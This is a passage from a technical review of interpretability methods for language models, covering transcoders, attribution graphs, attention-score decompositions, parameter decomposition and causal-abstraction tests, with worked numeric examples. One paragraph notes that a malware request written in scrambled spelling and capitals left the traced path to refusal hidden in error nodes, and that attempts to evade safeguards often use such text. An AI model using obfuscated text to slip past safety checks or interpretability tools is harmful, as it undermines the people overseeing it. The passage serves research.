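The main obstacle to tracing one latent's effect on another is the nonlinear layers between them. In a transformer these are the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token's vector separately. A latent's direction usually feeds many of their neurons, and how much each neuron passes on depends on its other inputs. For example, a neuron might add its inputs, subtract 1.5 and apply a ReLU. If one latent contributes 1 and nothing else is active, strengthening it slightly doesn't change the output, because the total stays below zero. If another latent also contributes 1, the neuron passes on the whole increase. The effect per unit is therefore 0 in one text and 1 in another, and the average of 0.5 is wrong for both.

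Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a latent for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of intervening on a single text. The intervention may show that this latent activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish latent sometimes fires without any effect.

Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with only a few latents active at a time. Each latent has an encoder direction e, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream. Later layers read the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. Latent i in one layer therefore contributes

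zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of latent j in a later layer at the same token. The strength zᵢ varies with the text, but the inner product dᵢ · eⱼ does not. It is the weight between the two latents.

The same product works with the vector of a vocabulary token in place of dᵢ. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests, without any need to examine texts on which the latent fired, that it responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. Transcoders also seem to be about as readable as SAEs. In a blind comparison on one small language model, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

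### One latent excites and another blocks

In an invented example, a latent for "question about a person" has the decoder direction (2, 0), and one for "famous person" has (1, −2). A later latent, "can't answer", has the encoder direction (1, 2) and an offset of −1. The dot product of each decoder direction with this encoder direction gives a weight of 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2 for the question latent and 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3 for the famous-person latent.

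| Question | Famous person | Sum before the ReLU | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The later "can't answer" latent fires only for questions about people who are not famous. The two effects add exactly before the ReLU, but the latent's final strength includes an interaction of 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. Blocking can also be partial. If the "famous person" latent fires at 0.2, the sum is 2 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so "can't answer" still fires weakly.

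*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a real circuit of this kind in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents. Such circuits are hard to spot because the suppressed latents are inactive. For a question about Michael Jordan, a list of active latents includes the known-entity latents but not the "can't answer" latents they suppress. The researchers found the circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

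### Weights that never matter

Every pair of latents in different layers has a weight, even if the two are unrelated. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, but if 10 million earlier latents had random directions, about 600 of them would have a cosine with a given encoder direction more than four times the typical size. Weights between unrelated latents are interference, which arises because the model stores more features than it has dimensions. They are harmless if the two latents never fire on the same text.

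Ameisen and colleagues saw the result in an 18-layer model. They listed the largest weights of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected latents were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. The list made more sense after they multiplied each weight by a measure of joint activity:

(E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) × weight

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the strengths of the earlier and later latents, and E is the average over many texts. A pair that never fires together gets zero.

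This correction also removes the negative weight between two latents when one always blocks the other. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 30 ask about an unknown person, 20 ask about a famous one and 50 do neither. In the example above, the "question" latent is active on all 30 prompts where "can't answer" fires, so its corrected weight is still 2. The "famous person" latent is active on none of those 30, because it always prevents "can't answer" from firing. Its weight of −3 therefore becomes 0, as an interference weight would.

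An intervention can distinguish a real block from an interference weight. Removing "famous person" on the 20 prompts turns "can't answer" on, whereas removing a latent that has only an interference weight changes nothing on real text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by joint activity misses blocks, and they suggest searching for inactive latents that would turn on if one other latent were removed. A dictionary can have tens of millions of inactive latents, so this search takes a lot of compute without a hypothesis about where to look.

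### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the latents active on one prompt and their effects on one another and on the next token. Ameisen and colleagues construct it in three steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They put these latents in place of the MLPs and leave attention as it was. The result is the replacement model.
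3. For one prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also freeze two things at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the factors that rescale activations between layers.

The second step alone gives a rough copy. On test prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but not very confident, the replacement with 10 million latents chose the same next token about half the time. After the third step the outputs match exactly, but adding back the errors would produce that match for any transcoder, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

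The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. An edge's value is the source's strength multiplied by its weight to the target, where the weight now includes routes through the frozen attention layers. Since the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' thresholds, the edges into a latent add up to its input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

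One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" excite latents for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and these excite "say DAG". Another graph covers a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The words "plays" and "sport" feed a path that raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Latents for Jordan feed a second path that raises the score of basketball and lowers that of football. The first path supplies candidates and the second selects among them, which is the kind of division of labour a grammar would describe.

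#### What the error nodes hide

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a chain of explanation ends wherever it reaches one. For one example prompt, about 80% of the important inputs to nodes came from latents or tokens rather than errors, but only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt. Using a separate transcoder for each layer barely changed the first figure, to 78%, but lowered the second to 37%. Longer chains probably account for much of the difference. If each step explains 80%, two steps together explain 64% and four explain 41%.

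The errors are also unevenly distributed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the input to the refusal latents. A transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data, and attempts to evade a model's safeguards often use such text.

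#### Checking the edges

Because the graph describes the local replacement model, its edges are hypotheses about the original network. Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing latents in the original network and measuring the effect on later latents and on the output. In the acronym example, they set each latent in a supernode to the negative of its original value. Suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents for saying "DA", as the graph predicted. In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing either path had a large effect on the output but a smaller one on the other path, which suggests that the two run in parallel.

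These tests are coarse because the researchers usually changed several latents at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention frozen, so neither the graph nor the test captures influences that work by redirecting attention.

Across pairs of latents, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged quickly in later layers. An edge between nearby layers is therefore better supported than a long chain.

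Ma and colleagues found that the effects of single latents don't always sum to their combined effect, so removing several nodes together needs a separate test.

It also helps to state in advance what would count against a circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites Hanna and Ameisen's work on whether language models plan rhymes, which sets two conditions. The latents must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word.

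### Circuits that keep the original MLPs

The sparse feature circuits method from Marks and colleagues connects SAE latents without replacing the MLPs. It uses interventions, along with gradients that estimate how a small change in one latent would affect another. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites its use for subject-verb agreement.

Keeping the original MLPs avoids the worry that a replacement might work differently, but it makes the edges local to each input, as in the example of the neuron that passes on either nothing or everything. Researchers can average over many sentences to get a circuit for a whole task, but opposite effects in different sentences would cancel. With transcoders, the weight between two features is the same for every input, so a change of sign must come from a different route, such as attention.

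### How attention selects what to move

Attention layers contain several heads, and each head determines which earlier tokens to take information from and how that information changes on the way. An attribution graph with frozen attention covers only how the information changes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but this explains very little because it doesn't show why the head took information from "Sally" and not from "visiting".

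For this choice, the head computes a score from a query, which it derives from the current token, and a key, which it derives from an earlier token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score into pairs of latents. If the current token's activation is a sum of directions fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the earlier token's is a sum of directions gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then

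score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

plus terms for offsets and reconstruction errors. W is a fixed matrix for each head. Each term is a product, so a query latent contributes nothing through a given pair unless the key latent is also active.

Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score of any name and another 3 if the name is an aunt's. "Sally", the aunt's name, scores 4, another name such as "Tom" scores 1, and "visiting" scores 0. The head then applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "Sally" gets 94% of the attention. Without the latent for an aunt's name, its score drops to 1 and its share to 42%. Its share would also drop, to 48%, if the text mentioned a second aunt whose name scored 4, even though Sally's own terms would be the same. The pair terms explain each token's score, but its share of the attention also depends on the competing tokens.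 Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every token but have no automatic way to find the important competitors.

#### Matching rules in real heads

In the "Sally" prompt, the researchers found two stages. First, heads at the token "Sally" matched a query latent for first names with a key latent for titles that come before names, and copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Later, heads at the second "Aunt" searched for both names in general and the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then suppressed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name on the "Sally" token, but only in the attention score calculation of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical aunts' names.

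They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, removing one head can make a real connection look unimportant.

A prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" gives evidence that one calculation used two separate rules. A query latent for "Mary" matched a key latent for "the token after Mary", and a query latent for an aunt's name matched a key latent for the same property. The crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, contributed little, whereas a single broad match between name-related directions would have produced all four combinations.

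The clearest case of selection concerns true and false statements. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance" heads, which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance" heads, which did so when they clashed. Both took similar information from the "banana" token, but the concordance heads turned it into a latent for plausible properties and the discordance heads turned it into one for discordant statements. The researchers had expected the model to work out the right colour first and then compare. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

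This could be a rule over a class of features, because the same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums. The eigenvalues of their weight matrices W fit this reading too. They tended to be positive in concordance heads, where similar queries and keys therefore tend to raise the score, and negative in discordance heads, where similar queries and keys tend to lower it. Kamath and colleagues call the conclusion preliminary, and it is unclear how many kinds of property the heads can check.

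To separate the attention heads' contributions, the researchers went back from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream. With 20 heads per layer, information travelling between two latents three layers apart can pass through one head or none at each layer, which gives 21³ = 9,261 routes. Using SAE latents at every layer reduces each route to a single step. But the original MLPs are then between the latents again, so the edges through them hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

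#### Finding the matching subspaces directly

Researchers who already know which property they are interested in can look for it without a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query in one property with keys that don't, while keeping the other properties the same. They average the matrix qkᵀ, which contains every product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate, over each group and subtract:

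ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | mismatch]

In the simplest case, the property is +1 or −1, and it appears along direction u in queries and direction v in keys. Matching pairs contribute uvᵀ on average and mismatched pairs contribute −uvᵀ. The other properties contribute equally to both groups and cancel, so the difference ΔC is 2uvᵀ. A standard decomposition of ΔC then gives the number of dimensions the property takes up and its directions in queries and keys.

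Lee and colleagues tested their method on single attention heads that they trained to find one item among 16 by two hidden properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. Swapping two items' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer separated them. They also report interpretable subspaces for categories and for binding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The subspaces the method finds depend on which contrasts a person chooses, so a clean subspace for "fruit" doesn't show that the network treats fruit as one class.

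### Making the computation sparse

Sparse activations don't guarantee a simple circuit. If 100 latents are active at each of two layers, there can be 10,000 edges between them. Several methods therefore also try to limit the connections. Jacobian SAEs use one dictionary for a layer's input and another for its output. Their training penalises the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents, so each output latent should depend on few input latents. Weight-sparse transformers keep most of their weights at zero during training. Their circuits may be easier to trace, but an ordinary model trained on the same text may not contain the same circuits.

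Parameter decomposition divides up the weights of an ordinary trained network instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces UVᵀ. Each piece reads the activation along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. For example, with V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 3), a piece reads the first coordinate and adds three times its value to the second coordinate of the output. The method trains the pieces so that only a few matter on any one input.

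To decide which pieces matter, the method has to consider removing them in any combination. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces together would wrongly count them as unused. Bushnaq and colleagues give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token and multiply the piece by

g + (1 − g)r

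where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, and one with importance 0 can take any strength up to its full one. During training, some values of r are random and others come from an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. One query piece, which responds to certain linking verbs such as "is", works with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. This resembles the pairs of latents in the attention heads Kamath and colleagues studied, but these pieces come from the network's own weights. The attention pieces typically span several heads, so searching one head at a time could miss them.

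The description is still far from complete. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the outputs differed moderately from the original's (a KL divergence of 0.83), but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a demand, because unused pieces all add a little noise that normally cancels, and an adversary can keep only the noise that points one way. At equal sparsity, their method lost less performance than transcoders did under the usual training objectives, but it had no clear advantage when they compared the methods across a range of objectives.

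The condition on selection poses a further difficulty because a separate transformer predicts the importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 400 million parameters in its layers alone, six times as many as the model under study. The pieces describe what the model can do at each step, but much of the information about when each piece matters is in this second transformer, which nobody has interpreted.

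### From one parse to a grammar

An attribution graph describes how features worked together on one prompt, much as a parse describes how words work together in one sentence. A grammar requires the same pattern of edges to hold across a class of features and prompts, including features that researchers did not use to find the pattern.

Extending the earlier example shows what this might look like. Suppose latents for three famous people have the decoder directions below, and "can't answer" still has the encoder direction (1, 2).

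| Latent | Decoder direction | Weight to "can't answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Albert Einstein | (0.5, −2) | −3.5 |
| Cleopatra | (−0.5, −2) | −4.5 |

All three directions contain the component (0, −2), which contributes −4 to each weight. The rest of each direction is specific to the person and contributes 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The shared component explains why the edge repeats. It also predicts that the latent for a fourth famous person with the same component will block "can't answer", and that removing the component from the Einstein latent will stop the block but leave intact most of what the model can output about Einstein. In this way, repeated relations among directions, the second condition, could produce rules of selection.

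As in the test for rules of interaction, researchers would sort the latents of a real dictionary into classes in advance and compare their predictions with those from shuffled classes. Here they would use half of each class to predict the sign and size of the other half's edges, then intervene on those latents in the original network. A second baseline is latents that tend to be active on the same inputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes this second comparison for image generators, by trying to correct a model's bias towards certain colours. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, changing latents that were neighbours in the graph worked more often than changing latents that were active together, and destroyed the object less often. It still destroyed a third of the objects, so the edges were informative but did not allow precise control.

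#### Patterns across prompts

Evidence for recurring patterns is limited, partly because latents are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger dictionaries seemed to give narrower latents. A rule about "say during" would therefore have to cover a group of latents, and people usually choose these groups by hand after looking at the graph. A pattern that depends on such a choice may be an artifact of the grouping.

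Connection weights computed over all texts do not depend on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that a latent for harmful requests receives input from latents for many specific kinds of harm, a pattern that holds across a class. They also found interpretable connections when they kept only the latents that were active on addition problems. Most other connections remained hard to understand, because of interference and because these weights leave out everything that passes through attention.

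Two other projects compare graphs across prompts. One of them, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), traces the latents behind a probe's reading of a concept and reports a stable core that different prompts share. It also compares graphs at adjacent layers for a single prompt, dividing the number of latents in both graphs by the number in either. This overlap is about 0.9 from the early middle layers on, which is what two graphs of 19 latents would have if they shared 18. The overlap doesn't show that a rule generalises, because it is measured on one prompt at a time. Graphs at adjacent layers should also share many latents anyway, since both trace back through the same early layers.

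Shared latents are also weaker evidence than shared edges. In the banana example, similar latents on the "banana" token led to opposite answers depending on which heads carried the information, so comparing latents alone could miss the difference that determined the answer.

The second project, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, groups latents into supernodes automatically, which could make large comparisons practical. An accompanying post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, expresses medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, and low confidence that it generalises broadly to larger models or long chains of reasoning. The validation relied on graph metrics and stability across prompts, so it still needs intervention experiments. Researchers can try such comparisons with the public library that Anthropic released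 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which produces attribution graphs for several open models.

#### Whose pattern is it?

An edge that recurs in a thousand graphs may still exist only in the replacement model, because all the graphs use the same transcoder. Suppose two features, x and y, always occur together in the training text. The network uses x to compute its answer, but the transcoder learned to use y. The transcoder still reconstructs the network's outputs perfectly on that text, and every graph has an edge from y that the network lacks. Only a text or an intervention that separates x from y can reveal the error.

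Ameisen and colleagues show how the choice of transcoder changes the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders for each layer has a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with latents in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. However, the separate transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the network really works this way, the simpler graph has the wrong structure.

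Researchers can look for edge patterns that appear with both kinds of transcoder and with several seeds. Single latents may not match between dictionaries, so researchers should compare classes of latents, such as all those for famous people. Different transcoders can still be wrong in the same way about features that always occur together, so the final test has to use the original network, with attention free to change, on texts where those features occur separately. For "can't answer", these texts could be questions about a famous person under an unfamiliar name, or about an unknown person described in the style of a celebrity profile.

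## Trying the parts in new combinations

The last of the six conditions, success in new combinations, must be tested on cases that weren't used to find the rule. Researchers can take a part from one run of a network, put it into another run, and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts. They can also leave some combinations out of the data while they look for the rule and then use the rule to predict them, as McCoy and colleagues did with pairs of fillers and roles.

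### Swapping a part between two runs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a source and a base. Researchers run the network on the source and record some of its activations. Then they run it on the base, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

To know what the output should be, researchers need a hypothesis in the form of an algorithm with separate steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from research on children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first works out P, whether the first pair matches, and Q, whether the second does, and then answers "yes" if P and Q are equal.

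Here is a simplified version of a small network they use. Each object is a 0 or a 1, and four units compare the objects:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The output is the absolute value of h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, where 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no".

| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 (no) |
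| Source | 0, 1 and 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

If h₁ and h₂ together represent P, the swap changes P from true to false. Q is already false, so the algorithm predicts "yes", which is what the network outputs. Both original runs gave "no", so the "yes" can't have been copied from the source run. Swapping h₁ alone would have changed nothing here, because h₁ is 0 in both runs.

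The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if a match like this holds for every such intervention. More formally, there must be a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a map ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm, such that

τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

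Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the matching task. No grouping of its neurons fitted the algorithm, but a rotation of one layer's axes did. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation until swaps along some of the new axes give the same outputs as the algorithm. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on test inputs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

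This score needs a baseline. If P and Q are each true half the time, half of the swaps of P should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would score 50%. A swap that always copied the source's answer would also score 50%. These two baselines would score 0% on the quarter of swaps where the predicted answer differs from both original answers, as in the table. It therefore helps to report those swaps separately.

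### Exchanging operation, operand and language

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Attribution graphs suggested that the computation had three parts: an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. The researchers then swapped each part separately by suppressing one group of latents and activating another.

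| Part | Latents suppressed | Latents activated instead | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym", at the last token in the middle layers | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size, at the token for "small" in early layers | Heat, from an English prompt with "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Signs of the prompt's language, at the last token in the first few layers | Signs of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

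The synonym and heat latents came from English prompts, but in the French and Chinese prompts they led to answers in French and Chinese. If they had only pushed the model towards particular English words, the answers would have been in English. When the researchers swapped the operation, latents for saying "large" also became weaker, while latents earlier in the graph did not change. This is good evidence that the model uses the same operation and operand across languages.

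To exchange the operations, Lindsey and colleagues activated the synonym latents at six times their strength in the original English prompt, though about four times was enough to change the output in all three languages. Such large changes can put a network in states that no text produces, so the result shows that the later layers can combine the parts, but not that they do so at normal strengths. The graphs also left out part of the computation, because the antonym latents seemed to act on "large" by changing attention patterns.

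The experiment covers nine of the twelve possible combinations of two operations, two operands and three languages. Three are the original prompts, and six come from exchanging either the operation or the operand. The remaining three, a synonym of "hot" in each language, would be a harder test because both the operation and the operand would have to be exchanged at once.

Swapping parts can also suggest which class of parts works in a circuit. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these latents fit less naturally into the circuit. A rule over US states might therefore describe the circuit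 better than a rule over places in general.

It is unclear how far the multilingual result extends. Of 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from successes, and they found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) offers some independent support. It reports shared multilingual representations in models trained on different mixtures of languages, even when no language dominated the training data. Changing a few language latents in these models also changed the output language, but those latents were in the final layers. The two results are compatible if early latents detect the language and late ones choose words in it.

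### When the map does the work

Swaps are convincing only if the network combines the parts, and a flexible map can do the combining instead. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the matching task. One unit stores P, another stores the final answer R, and the output copies R, so P has no effect on the output. But Q is true exactly when P equals R, so a researcher could define Q as "P equals R". Changing P while keeping Q fixed then requires changing R as well, and the output changes just as the two-step algorithm predicts. The map recalculates the answer this way for every swap, so every swap succeeds.

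Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. They mainly assume that different inputs never produce identical activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has an activation that leads to it. Suppose the map gives each activation a code with two halves, and a swap joins half of the source's code to half of the base's code. The new code can identify both inputs, but no real input has to produce it, so the map can translate it into any activation, including one that gives the predicted output. The map then contains the answers, as did the table that made any language compositional.

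The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested networks on the matching task, and their most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random. They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They used an algorithm whose intermediate variable was whether the names followed the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models, and also aligned it with small trained models that couldn't do the task.

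#### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation cannot calculate "P equals R", so this restriction rules out the example above. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But linear maps would miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one.

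Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which one direction distinguishes men from women but doesn't affect the verb, while another controls whether the verb is "is" or "are". The activation is (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", where a negative second coordinate gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". Giving "the man" the position of "the woman" along a new axis halfway between the two directions adds (1, 1) to its activation. The result is (0, 0.5), so the verb changes to "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5) and "is". Both swaps fit the false rule that women take "are".

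In this example, the ordinary runs reveal the mistake, because the unedited model uses "is" for both sentences. But if every test sentence were about one man or several women, the false rule would fit the ordinary runs too. Another check is to swap the two directions separately. Swapping gender alone doesn't change the verb, and neither does swapping number alone, since both subjects are singular. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such spurious links in trained models, in tests of syntactic agreement and two-digit addition.

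*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot make any vector longer. This should prevent a map from amplifying a faint trace into a strong signal. However, rotations are still allowed because they don't change a vector's length, so the axis that mixes gender and number would still pass. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Showing that also requires specifying which block of the network's variables corresponds to which step of the algorithm.

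Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it no longer aligned the algorithm with an untrained Pythia model. It still worked perfectly for the trained model, where a linear map also worked reasonably well. The flexible map had apparently learned facts about particular names in the untrained model and something more general in the trained one. Researchers should therefore report the score on new inputs and the score that the same kind of map reaches on an untrained copy of the network.

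### Leaving combinations out

Besides testing whether a rule extends to new parts, such as new names, we can test whether familiar parts still work in unfamiliar combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, did this for probes and SAEs, using artificial activations whose true factors and directions they knew. Each input had k active factors with strengths between 0 and 1. The activation was the sum of those factors' directions, weighted by their strengths, in a space with fewer dimensions than the total number of factors. The task was to predict whether the first factor's strength was above 0.5.

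With 100 factors, the first factor appeared in training only alongside others from the first half of the list. Factors from the second half also appeared in training. The test inputs combined the first factor only with factors from the second half, so they were new combinations of factors that had appeared in training.

A smaller example shows why linear probes can fail this test. Give three factors the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with two factors active at a time. Suppose factors 1 and 3 are never active together in the training data, and the probe reads only the first coordinate.

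| Active factors | Activation | Probe's reading for factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 at 0.9, factor 2 at 0.8 | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 |
| Factor 2 at 0.9, factor 3 at 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.1) | −0.8 |
| Factor 1 at 0.9, factor 3 at 0.8 (new) | (0.1, −0.8) | 0.1 |

The probe makes no mistakes on the training pairs, where its reading is above 0.5 only if factor 1 is. On the new pair, factor 3 cancels most of factor 1. No linear probe could read factor 1 exactly in all three cases, because it would have to give 1 for the first direction and 0 for the other two. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear probe's readings for them must also add up to zero.

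The point (0.1, −0.8) still determines the strengths, because the only way to build it from at most two of these directions with positive strengths is 0.9 of the first and 0.8 of the third. An SAE encoder can't recover the strengths for every pair either, because each latent applies a single ReLU to a linear reading. The latent for factor 1 would have to read the first coordinate when factors 1 and 2 are active, but the first coordinate minus the second when factors 1 and 3 are active.

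The gap between linear and nonlinear methods grows with scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method but about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

#### Which step of the SAE fails

A method called FISTA searches for a new sparse code for each input instead of using a trained encoder. It starts with every strength at zero, adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinks them towards zero, and repeats. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave it the true directions, it reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 factors, so the task was solvable at every size they tried.

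They then kept a trained SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly improved the recovery of the true factors, because many of the directions were wrong and adjusting their strengths could not correct them. An encoder can fail on its own, as the three-factor example shows, but here the main problem was the dictionary. One plausible cause is that training encourages the SAE to learn compound latents.

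Classical dictionary learning did better on problems of moderate size. It alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the directions to fit them. With up to 500 factors, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. In a case with 100 factors and 47 dimensions, its recovery score, an average correlation with the true factors, rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. SAEs did worse than the linear probe regardless of how much data they had. With 10,000 factors, classical dictionary learning also failed, with a recovery score of about 0.3. Its scores on familiar and new combinations were similar, which suggests that it had failed to learn the factors in the first place.

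The evidence from real models is weaker. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for classical dictionary learning, 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations and 94.6% for an SAE. These tests did not hold out combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so for natural text. The results show that the method is practical with 16,384 latents, but not that it handles new combinations in language models.

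### Do the factors have to be linear and orthogonal?

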